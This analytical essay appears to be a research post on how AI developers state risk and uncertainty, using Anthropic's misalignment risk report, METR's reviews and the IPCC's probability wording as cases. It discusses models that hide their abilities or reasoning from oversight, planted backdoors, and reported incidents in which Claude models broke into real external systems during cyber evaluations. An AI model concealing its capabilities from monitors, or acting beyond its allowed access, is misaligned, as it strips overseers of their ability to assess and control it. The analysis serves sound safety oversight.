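To see how much the words leave open, we can give them invented ranges and measure harm as a fraction of one full catastrophe. Let "very low" mean 0.1 to 1 per cent, "low" 1 to 10 per cent, "somewhat low" 10 to 50 per cent and "high" 80 to 100 per cent. The factor with no level could be anything from 10 to 100 per cent. The terms are then:

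| Term | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.008% | 1.0% |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.001% | 0.5% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.010% | 1.0% |
| Sum | 0.019% | 2.5% |

The highest sum is about 130 times the lowest. On the same scale, the sum could be rated "low", "very low" or lower, so two readers could accept all of Anthropic's levels and still disagree about the overall rating.

The sum also leaves out unlisted pathways and engineered misalignment. Anthropic covers unlisted pathways with Claim 7, that its threat modelling is sufficient. Thezvi disagrees, arguing that a company that has prepared for eight dangers has shown little about a ninth unless it has tested its general defences on dangers it had not prepared for. The objection is strong, given how insensitive people are to branches missing from a fault tree.

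Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low. Anthropic argues that planting a capable backdoor unnoticed would be difficult, and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. But thezvi points out that someone could introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and cause much worse harm than they intended.

### The claim about covert capabilities

Several of the factors depend on Claim 1, that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A covert capability is the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to assess and restrain a model. This shared dependence makes it less surprising for every factor to be at the top of its range at once.

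Claim 1 doesn't appear in the equations, but it supports the levels that do:

- Anthropic judges the harm from known misalignment by the misbehaviour it can see. A model with strong covert capabilities might be hiding something worse.
- It has never found severe pervasive misalignment in its earlier models, which is reassuring only if those models could not have concealed it.
- It can step in only when it notices a problem.

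According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did.

A judgement about capability therefore enters the risk estimate through Claim 1, which is supported by an inability argument. In Anthropic's tests, models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. These tests have the usual weaknesses, and a model that was good at concealment might also hide that ability during testing.

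Anthropic lists this among its limitations. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that models may recognise tests more consistently and understand their oversight better than researchers believe. Thezvi still thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now.

An example shows how much depends on it. The first column of invented figures takes one value from each of the ranges above, and the second shows what might happen if Claim 1 were false:

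| Factor | Claim 1 true | Claim 1 false |
|---|---|---|
| Known: probability | 90% | 90% |
| Known: harm | 3% | 10% |
| Known: share not prevented | 3% | 30% |
| Pervasive: probability | 0.3% | 5% |
| Pervasive: harm | 50% | 50% |
| Pervasive: share not prevented | 30% | 80% |
| Context-dependent: probability × harm | 3% | 10% |
| Context-dependent: share not prevented | 3% | 30% |
| **Total expected harm** | **0.2%** | **7.7%** |

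The total rises about 36-fold, although only one factor rises more than tenfold, because the increases multiply one another.

If "unlikely" means that Claim 1 has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the overall expected harm is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 7.7, or just under 1 per cent. About four-fifths of it comes from the case where Claim 1 is false. If the chance is 1 per cent, the expected harm is 0.3 per cent, and if it is 20 per cent, the expected harm is 1.7 per cent. On the invented scale, the total passes from "very low" to "low" when the chance reaches about 10.5 per cent, so the rating in this example depends on what probability "unlikely" stands for.

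The same figures support Thezvi's rejection of Claim 6. Thezvi argues that people are unlikely to have prevented harm from pervasive misalignment they haven't detected. The factor is meant to apply if such misalignment exists, in which case Claim 1 has probably failed. If Claim 1 starts with a 10 per cent chance of being false, assuming that unknown pervasive misalignment exists raises that chance to 65 per cent. The share of harm not prevented should then be about 62 per cent, which seems too high to call "somewhat low".

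Claim 3 has a similar problem. Anthropic says its four lines of support show that unknown pervasive misalignment is "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "unlikely", and concludes that it is "very unlikely" overall. Suppose that "unlikely" leaves a doubt of 10 per cent and "somewhat unlikely" a doubt of 30 per cent. If the four were independent reasons for the same conclusion, multiplying the doubts, as Bloomfield and Rushby's rule requires, would give 0.09 per cent. But at least two of the four, experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones, depend on models being unable to hide what they are doing. If all four failed together, the remaining doubt could be as high as 10 per cent.

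Thezvi also worries that Anthropic knows in advance what its tests of current models will measure, and so may end up shaping its models to do well on them. The same concern appears in a review of the chapter that Claude wrote and Anthropic printed in the report.

### From "very low" to "low"

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, Anthropic raised its rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

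Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an evaluation partner had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but that a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

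A model that believes it is in a simulation has not shown that it wants to harm anyone, so the incidents are weak evidence about its goals, but they are stronger evidence about Claim 5. Thezvi notes that Anthropic found the incidents only when it went back over its records after the events at OpenAI, and asks how sure the company can be that it would notice a misaligned model. The first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, also missed some incidents. In August Anthropic found a fourth, from January, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. That is reassuring about the past, but Claim 5 holds only if Anthropic notices a problem in time to prevent the harm.

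Anthropic nevertheless wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", and attributed the higher rating to increased uncertainty. The two ratings are consistent under Ord and colleagues' formula, with "very low" as the risk if the argument is sound and "low" as the risk after allowing for the chance that it isn't. The incidents made that chance look larger without showing which factor was wrong, so it was reasonable to raise the overall rating. But Anthropic didn't say how large it thought the chance was, so readers can't tell what evidence would lower the rating again.

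Thezvi agrees that uncertainty about the argument justifies at least "low", and leans towards "medium". He doubts that "very low" could ever have been justified. A sum of harms can't be smaller than any one of its terms, so if the risk from engineered misalignment is low, as Claim 8 states, the total must be at least low. Anthropic could answer that "very low" described only the listed pathways, or that it used "low" more loosely in Claim 8 than in the overall rating. Either answer would be easier to assess if the ratings had fixed ranges. He also notes that, in a later chapter, Anthropic retroactively changed a February rating from "very low" to "low", which suggests that even Anthropic finds it hard to draw the line between the two.

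### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the chapter for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes METR's position as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low. These positions are compatible because a reviewer can conclude that the risk is low for other reasons, without accepting that Anthropic's factors and claims support that conclusion.

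The review is useful but limited support for the rating. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the claims supported one another, but had no separate access to the evidence for Claim 1, on which many of the other claims depend. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

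METR had much more information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, because Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

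## How was doubt reported about the threshold for AI-accelerated research?

Anthropic also has a capability threshold for AI research, because a model that greatly speeds up the development of its successors could make every other danger arrive sooner. In February 2026 the company rated the risk from automated research "very low", but by 10 November it was treating the threshold as met. The measured pace of progress rose much more gradually than this change in its assessment suggests.

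### Three versions of the threshold

Anthropic has changed what counts as crossing the threshold for AI-accelerated research. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* describes the March 2025 version, and the company's own policies give the two later versions.

| In force from | The threshold is met when |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, or speed up scaling too much |
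| February 2026 | a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| July 2026 (version 3.4) | models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation |

Version 3.4 sets two conditions for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress, and it must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to the automation of research or engineering, rather than to more staff or computing power. The new rate has to be double both what the company would have expected and its fastest pace over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

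The February test was about what a model could do, but the July test is partly about how fast the company is moving and why, which cannot be settled by evaluating a single model.

A footnote explains doubling with an example. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year.

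The same footnote warns that doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He based this on Anthropic's figure that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Others at METR disagree, and the estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. Even if he is right, the threshold could be far from being met. If, for example, progress rises with the square root of research effort when computing power stays fixed, doubling the effort would raise the pace by only 41 per cent, and it would take four times the effort to double the pace.

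### February: a survey of 16 staff

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was "far from being able to fully automate" the work needed for research in key domains. It based this mainly on a survey of 16 staff about how they used the model. Readers saw only a summary of the survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also drew on private research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

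In its original review in May, METR found that this evidence did not adequately support the "very low" rating. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

The miscount makes little difference to the statistics. If all 16 people asked say no, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of similar staff who would say yes is 17 per cent. With 15 people, it is 18 per cent. But this limit only covers uncertainty about what staff believe, and they could all be wrong about how much a model helps them. Asking 160 people instead of 16 would not correct that error and would make the wrong answer look more certain.

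METR's more serious objection was that the argument overlooked how much a model could accelerate research before fully automating it. The threshold then in force concerned the pace of research, and a model that cannot replace a single researcher might still help all of them enough to double that pace. The claim that the model was "far from full automation" therefore didn't establish that it was below the threshold.

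METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but by May it also had its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and no one had publicly reported the model automating a key domain. Given this additional evidence, which Anthropic had not presented, the February conclusion was probably right.

### August and September: from tasks to trends

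By the August Risk Report, Anthropic was less confident, because its models had become too capable for the task-based tests. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The threshold concerns this acceleration. In May, METR had instead complained that the February report gave too little support for a conclusion METR accepted.

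Once the tasks were no longer informative, the remaining evidence was the trend across models. Anthropic tracks this trend with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. To measure the acceleration, an analyst fits one line to the older models and another to the newer ones, then divides the second slope by the first. In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas gives a made-up example in which the index used to rise 15 points a year and now rises 30, so the pace has doubled.

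A single jump in capability is hard to tell from a faster pace of progress. Anthropic's trend through Opus 4.6 rose about 13.6 points a year, and Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, a less capable model that came out later, was only about 1 point above the trend. If all other progress stays on the old trend, a 5.8-point jump makes progress look 1.4 times as fast when measured over one year, but only 1.2 times as fast over two. If the pace had really increased, the ratio would stay high over the longer period.

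In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling in the pace of research attributable to AI. That finding would be correct if the pace had less than doubled, had doubled only briefly, or had doubled for some other reason. According to thezvi, the card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. This is well short of 2 if 1.5 is the best guess, but "at least" also allows for a pace that had already doubled.

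The estimate soon rose. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a figure of 1.7 in the system card for a later model, Haiku 5.5.

### November: METR's assessment from inside

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. It wanted to know whether the company's capabilities were growing faster, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. thezvi quotes METR's list of what it could use:

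- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks;
- past gains in algorithmic efficiency, and figures for training compute;
- headcount, and which staff were responsible for which advances;
- code output and spending on AI agents;
- internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

METR's review drew on far more than a survey of 16 people, although the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases. METR reported a different degree of doubt for each of its answers.

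| Question | METR's answer | Doubt it stated |
|---|---|---|
| How fast has the index grown since October 2025, compared with before? | 1.9 times as fast | 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| How fast are models improving on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025? | About twice as fast | 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| How much of today's acceleration is due to AI? | About 80% | Very uncertain |
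| Did faster growth in training compute cause it? | No | Confident |
| Will a bottleneck stop further progress within 12 months? | No sign of a significant one | Not confident |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 describes uncertainty in the slope of one index. The range from 1.3 to 3 is METR's wider judgement about the pace of improvement, and Thomas notes that the estimate also changes with the choice of method. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers very different amounts of progress, though it looks fairly narrow as a ratio of speeds. In the footnote's example, where a normal year brings a ninefold gain, a pace of 1.5 would bring a 27-fold gain, 1.9 a 65-fold gain, and 2.8 a 470-fold gain.

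METR named possible errors in both directions. The index might exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. The baseline pace, from 2023 to 2025, might also have been unusually slow. If a fairer baseline were 20 per cent higher, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. But automating more research tasks could speed progress up further.

The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Infobae reports that METR said its figure was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because it included new, unreleased models. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no change of pace since.

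### Doubt about the cause

Under the policy, the cause of the speed-up matters as well as its size. METR could rule out the most obvious rival explanation, faster growth in training compute. It was less sure about the rest, and thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. As Thomas points out, methods, data and the organisation of research can all change at the same time.

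Staff told METR that AI was helping mainly as an assistant and made few fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that this would change soon. Anthropic could be close to the acceleration part of its threshold while still a long way from replacing its researchers, a possibility that METR had said was missing from the February argument.

Unlike February's reassuring survey results, the new ones were alarming. In informal polls on the company's Slack, people using the most capable internal model estimated that they were on average around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. It was right to be as sceptical of these results as it had been of February's.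 If progress rose with the square root of effort, a 12-fold gain across the company would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, which is above the top of METR's broad range. Either the staff were exaggerating, or more research effort speeds up progress less than the square root implies, or both.

Code output also gives an inflated impression of how fast models improve. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figure that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Over a similar period, the pace on the index roughly doubled.

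### What the redactions removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose which ones relied on redacted material.

A reader can therefore see the 1.9 and its interval but can't check the 80 per cent. thezvi takes METR to be implying that it was allowed to publish only part of its argument and that the full case is stronger. However, Infobae reports that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the data. The missing pages might contain stronger evidence of acceleration, or mostly evidence that experts could interpret in several ways.

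Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drove the speedup would be commercially damaging and would give other developers a "roadmap". The second reason has some merit, since faster rivals would increase the danger. But it applies much less to a probability, because Anthropic could publish its estimate of the chance that AI had doubled its pace without showing others how to do the same.

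McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood in relation to the policy.

Others gave a verdict at once. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report alongside the policy and thought the "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed". thezvi found the result unsurprising but was surprised how many people had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

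### Two filings, eight days apart

Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In the 2 November version, the company warned that it might imminently meet its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. It based this warning more on internal estimates and expectations about future models than on current models. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays TechCrunch's account, adds that Anthropic had not yet identified any current model that had passed the threshold and was still assessing the data.

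According to Enter.co's *Anthropic*, the company admitted in the same filing that it had previously failed to identify or appreciate a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Anthropic's data on its pace arrive late, so a verdict of "not met" describes the position some time earlier. If the pace is rising, the verdict will tend to be too reassuring.

The version of 10 November treated the threshold as met. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relies on Gizmodo's reporting, reports that AI had accelerated Anthropic's research and that the company expected the pace to rise considerably with the next generations of models. Playtech describes this as a reassessment of what future models might do, not necessarily a response to any recent discovery.

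Anthropic can't have been much surprised by METR's report, which came out between the two filings, because it had supplied the data and had the chance to redact the text. Another possible explanation is the policy's wording. Since July the threshold had been met if Anthropic either observed or *expected* a doubling. A company that already expected future models to double the pace was arguably past the threshold on 2 November, so "might imminently meet" would have meant only that it might soon expect what it already expected. Anthropic could answer that its expectation wasn't yet firm enough to count, or that it wasn't yet satisfied that AI would be the cause. Outsiders can't tell whether either was true, because neither "expect" nor "plausible" has a number attached.

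The change from "might meet" to "met" had practical consequences. For models past this threshold, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep a complete log of critical AI development work, and have AI search that log for signs of danger. If a Risk Report covering such models leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions, Anthropic must also get an outside review of it. Until then, the company had been working towards outside review of the reports.

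### What "met" and "not met" left out

If the threshold had required an observed doubling, METR's interval would have included values both above and below it. The chance that the pace had at least doubled was about 40 per cent, if we treat 1.9 as the middle estimate and assume that the uncertainty above it follows half a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. METR's central judgement was "around twice", which puts the chance closer to 50 per cent. A company that had to choose between "met" and "not met" could defend either. The verdict changed from "not met" in September to "met" in November, but the estimates behind it rose gradually, from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then to 1.9.

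Doubt about the cause lowers the figure if the question is whether AI by itself had doubled the pace. Suppose that AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the acceleration. AI then accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one. The total would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to have doubled the pace.

| Share of the acceleration due to AI | Total needed for AI alone to double the pace | Chance, given METR's interval |
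|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 40% |
| 80% | 2.25 | 20% |
| 60% | 2.67 | 4% |

The policy requires only a plausible case that a doubling is substantially due to automation, and METR's estimate of 80 per cent easily meets that standard. But a reader who hears that a company has crossed a threshold for AI-accelerated research could reasonably assume the stricter meaning, and in that sense it was more likely than not that the company hadn't crossed it yet.

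The forecast conceals the most. Suppose one company thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its pace has already doubled and, if it hasn't, a 70 per cent chance that the next models will double it. A second company thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that its pace has already doubled, but an 80 per cent chance that the next models will double it.

- First company: 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.82
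- Second company: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.81

Both developers expect a doubling with about the same confidence, so both could announce that they have met the threshold. At the first, the acceleration may well have begun, and the people reviewing its safety work may already be short of time. The second probably has time to prepare before its next models arrive.

There are good reasons to let an expectation trigger the safeguards. Anthropic says it has previously noticed acceleration too late, and the kind of security projects it plans take time to finish. But the policy sets no date by which the expected doubling must arrive. If progress slows in 2027, Anthropic will still have met its threshold in November 2026, because it expected the doubling then.

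## Which form of summary serves the person who decides?

When Anthropic treated its threshold as met, readers learned which safeguards had to follow, but not how sure the company was or what would change its mind. An executive, board member or regulator who has to approve a release needs to know both, and may have an hour to read and no technical training. In a 2025 paper on confidence, Barrett and colleagues describe a rational decision in four stages. The decision-maker lists the possible actions and their consequences, puts a value on each consequence, estimates how probable each one is under each action, and picks the action with the best expected result. Barrett and colleagues think a summary should ideally help with the first three stages.

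The phrase "cannot rule out" helps with none of them. Two weighted branches give the probabilities but leave out the options and losses unless the author adds them, as the earlier comparison with the full tree showed.

### Does the decision-maker understand the case?

In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues warned that a good safety case may no longer show that its writers understood the system, because companies decide under time pressure and AI can produce coherent documents that nobody really understands. They asked whether understanding could become an explicit part of the decision that others can assess, what safety cases would have to add, and how the answers change as uncertainty and the stakes increase.

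In this method, the decision-maker states in writing, "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D". She must show that she understands the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and the reason for choosing it over another. For each, she should be able to trace the reasoning, explain it in her own words, predict what would happen if the facts changed, challenge the case and say how to revise it. She can rely on someone else's understanding if she explains why she trusts it.

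She also lists what she doesn't understand and notes whether the decision depends on it, which is a good rule for deciding what to put in a summary. In the invented decision tree, a board member needs to know about the doubt over elicitation, because settling it could reverse the recommendation. The summary can leave out where the 2 per cent for sound tests came from, because any figure from 0.5 to 5 per cent leads to the same choice.

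Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy tried the method over 12 weeks. They played the experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, an imaginary maker of robots that work alongside people. Its chief executive wanted to use a coding agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. The team had to consider whether the agent might make dangerous mistakes or scheme, which means secretly working against the company.

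The team began with Google DeepMind's own argument that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming. This was little use to RobotCorp because the argument covered use inside Google, under Google's oversight, and because reviewers had taken "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. So the team changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in controls and gather evidence for a later deployment decision. Barrett and colleagues' main finding is that checking their understanding in this way improved the decision and the design of the system, as well as the documents.

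To see how the method copes with greater uncertainty, they also applied it to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book which claims that superintelligent AI built with current techniques would wipe out humanity. They distinguish four situations:

- People can test the system fully, so they can check the answer directly.
- People can test the system only in part, so they have to state the doubt that remains.
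- The system doesn't exist yet but resembles earlier ones, so people judge the argument against precedent and theory.
- Nothing like the system has ever existed, so people can judge only the quality of the reasoning.

A finished model that has failed its proxy tasks probably belongs in the second group, and a forecast about a developer's next models probably belongs in the third. Anyone who combines the two in a summary should state which numbers came from tests and which from precedent. In the last two situations, Barrett and colleagues recommend steps that increase understanding, such as gradual deployment.

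The trial shows that people can apply the method, but not that it leads to better decisions. The team devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding but never gave them to anyone. It gathered no evidence about the new controls and did not analyse confidence or residual risk. No second team worked on the same problem with an ordinary safety case, and the people who judged the method had helped to develop it. However, writing the statements forced team members to admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had built themselves, and an executive who has read only a summary will presumably have more gaps than they did.

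### Four ratings and a signed statement

Barrett and colleagues (2025) propose a diagram for executives that rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. In their cyber misuse example, the numerical confidence is low. They think this may be realistic and would expect the executive to ask why it is low.

The diagram could come with a "sentencing statement", an idea from Bloomfield and Rushby. In it, an evaluator gives her judgement and states that she understands the system, can follow the reasoning from evidence to claim and has actively looked for doubts. She also says what evidence could prove her wrong, which is probably the most useful part for a board because members then know what to watch for after the release.

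Barrett and colleagues say that decision-makers would benefit from knowing the main remaining doubts as well as the level of confidence, but the four ratings don't record those doubts. The ratings also omit the probability that the model is dangerous if the argument fails, which matters a great deal when confidence is low. The diagram needs a fifth entry for that probability.

Barrett and colleagues also advise authors to state the chance of harm rather than the chance of safety, because the latter may encourage risk-taking. Patients are more likely to accept a drug if they hear that it has a 90 per cent chance of no side effects than if they hear that it has a 10 per cent chance of causing some. But choosing either wording steers the reader, so it seems fairer to print both.

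These are proposals rather than findings, and Barrett and colleagues recommend testing such diagrams in randomised trials with the intended readers, run by people who did not design the diagrams.

### How people read words for probabilities

Better evidence comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives phrases such as "very likely" fixed numerical meanings. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand these phrases as intended. They showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each one, the volunteers estimated the probability the authors had in mind and gave the lowest and highest plausible values.

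One group saw only the words. A second could also open the IPCC's table of definitions by clicking a button. The other two groups saw a numerical range beside each phrase, either the official one or a narrower one. The table below combines the first two groups and the last two:

| Phrase | IPCC definition | Median reading without a range in the sentence | Median reading with a range |
|---|---|---|---|
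| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without a numerical range, the median reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Adding a range cut the share of estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53 to 41 per cent. Half the readers still put "very unlikely" at about 17 per cent or more, although the stated range was below 10. Some of the errors may be due to confusing sentences, such as one about how unlikely it was that heat waves would *not* become more frequent.

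A larger experiment from 2014 found much the same. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the results. Almost 11,000 people read eight sentences in one of 17 languages, and were randomly assigned to see the phrases with or without ranges. Ranges raised the share who read "very unlikely" as the IPCC intended from about 16 to 32 per cent, and the share for "very likely" from about 19 to 37 per cent. The gains for the two milder phrases were smaller. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* gives the overall figures as 27 per cent without numbers and 40 per cent with them, so most readings were still wrong even when the range was printed.

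In both experiments, people read the phrases as closer to 50 per cent than the authors meant. If that carries over to AI, a board will tend to overestimate a risk that a developer calls "very unlikely" and underestimate one that it calls "very likely". We don't know whether it does, because the participants were volunteers and members of the public, and a board member can ask the author what a word means.

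Knowing one official scale of probability words may not help a reader interpret another. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists three definitions of "likely": 66 to 90 per cent for the European Food Safety Authority, 66 to 100 for the IPCC and 60 to 90 for NATO. Anthropic's risk ratings of "low" and "very low" have no numerical scale.

According to *Verbal probabilities*, organisations still prefer words partly to avoid false precision. A numerical range also avoids it. Budescu and colleagues recommend making the range as wide or as narrow as the evidence justifies. In their study, people who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ones themselves, and these fell entirely within the IPCC's definitions 39 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for people who saw the official ranges.

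The width of a probability range matters when a decision depends on a small probability. In the invented example, the safeguards are worth their cost only if the probability is above 5.6 per cent. The board cannot decide from "very unlikely (under 10 per cent)" because that range includes values on both sides of the break-even point, but it can conclude from "very unlikely (1 to 4 per cent)" that the safeguards are not worth their cost.

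### How much analysis a decision needs

Not every decision justifies a full tree. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineer at Stanford University, set out six levels of treating uncertainty in *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (1996). The right-hand column applies them to the invented example, where the losses are those from releasing the model without safeguards:

| Level | What the analyst does | In the example |
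|---|---|---|
| 0 | Identifies the hazard | The tests may have missed a dangerous ability |
| 1 | Assumes the worst case | The model is over the threshold, for a loss of 100 |
| 2 | Uses a plausible upper bound | Elicitation and proxies both failed, for an expected loss of 60 |
| 3 | Uses a best estimate | The tests were sound, for an expected loss of 2 |
| 4 | Gives one probability distribution for the loss | There is a 9.9% chance of a loss of 100 |
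| 5 | Gives several distributions, to show doubt about the probabilities | The chance is 2, 10, 20 or 60%, each with its own weight |

Levels 1 and 2 suit a quick screening. A company can stop there if it could tolerate the worst case, or if the safeguards are so cheap that it would add them anyway. "Cannot rule out" is a level 0 statement, and treating a model as over the threshold is a level 1 response. Combining the two makes sense when safeguards are cheap.

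Level 3 is risky here. In the most likely scenario the tests were sound, and a developer who considered only that scenario would leave the safeguards out, even though adding them is better on average across all the scenarios.

A high-stakes, irreversible decision, such as publishing a model's weights, requires at least level 4. Level 5 is better if the developer can wait, because it helps show whether more testing would be worthwhile. The main advantage of the weighted-branch summary over a single percentage is that it is a short version of level 5.

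### What the EU Code asks for

Regulators can also influence the form of the summary. Developers can follow the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As Touzet and colleagues point out, the Code calls for developers who sign it to model systemic risks. Its 2025 text calls for estimates of both the probability and the severity of harm. Developers can express the result as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in words or in numbers, so they could comply by rating a risk "moderate".

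The Code is more demanding about safety margins. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must allow for gains in ability after the assessment, tests that failed to elicit the model's full abilities, and safeguards that people bypass. In their reports to the EU's AI Office, they must explain these margins and describe the foreseeable conditions in which their justification would no longer hold.

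The size of a margin is hard to judge when the estimate is a word rather than a number. With numbers, the developer in the invented example could halve its limit from 5.6 to 2.8 per cent. It would then keep the safeguards even after confirming that elicitation was full, because the remaining 4.4 per cent chance of being over the threshold would exceed the new limit. A regulator could see exactly how the margin had changed the decision.

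### A report in layers

A developer doesn't have to choose a single form for every reader. It could put a verdict on the first page, the weighted branches on the second and the full tree in an appendix. For the invented model, the first page might read:

> There is about a 10 per cent chance (range 5 to 20) that the model is over the threshold, and about a 90 per cent chance that it is below. The developer recommends adding safeguards, which is the better choice if the chance of being over the threshold is above 5.6 per cent. The main doubt is whether testers drew out everything the model can do. If a further check shows that they did, the chance of being over falls to about 4 per cent and the developer would no longer recommend adding safeguards.

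The second page would give the branches for sound and misleading tests, the expected loss from each option, and the 6 per cent chance that elicitation and proxies both failed. The appendix would show where every probability came from.

Readers may not go past the first page, and the 2009 experiment suggests that this worry is justified. For the four phrases in the table, readers who saw only the words gave ranges that fitted the IPCC's definitions 6 per cent of the time. For readers who could open the definitions with one click, the figure was only 14 per cent. If a number could change the decision, the author should put it in the verdict rather than rely on the reader to look it up.

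The board could also use Barrett and colleagues' tests of understanding. Before a vote, the chair might ask what would happen to the recommendation if the proxies proved invalid. A member who can't answer needs to read the second page or explain whose judgement she is relying on. Nobody has shown that such questions work, but they would take only a few minutes.

Few board members will check the appendix, and they may take its length as a sign that someone else has. A named reviewer should therefore sign a statement that she has checked the appendix and that the first two pages follow from it. The arithmetic is the easiest part to check, because the branches have to add up to the total.

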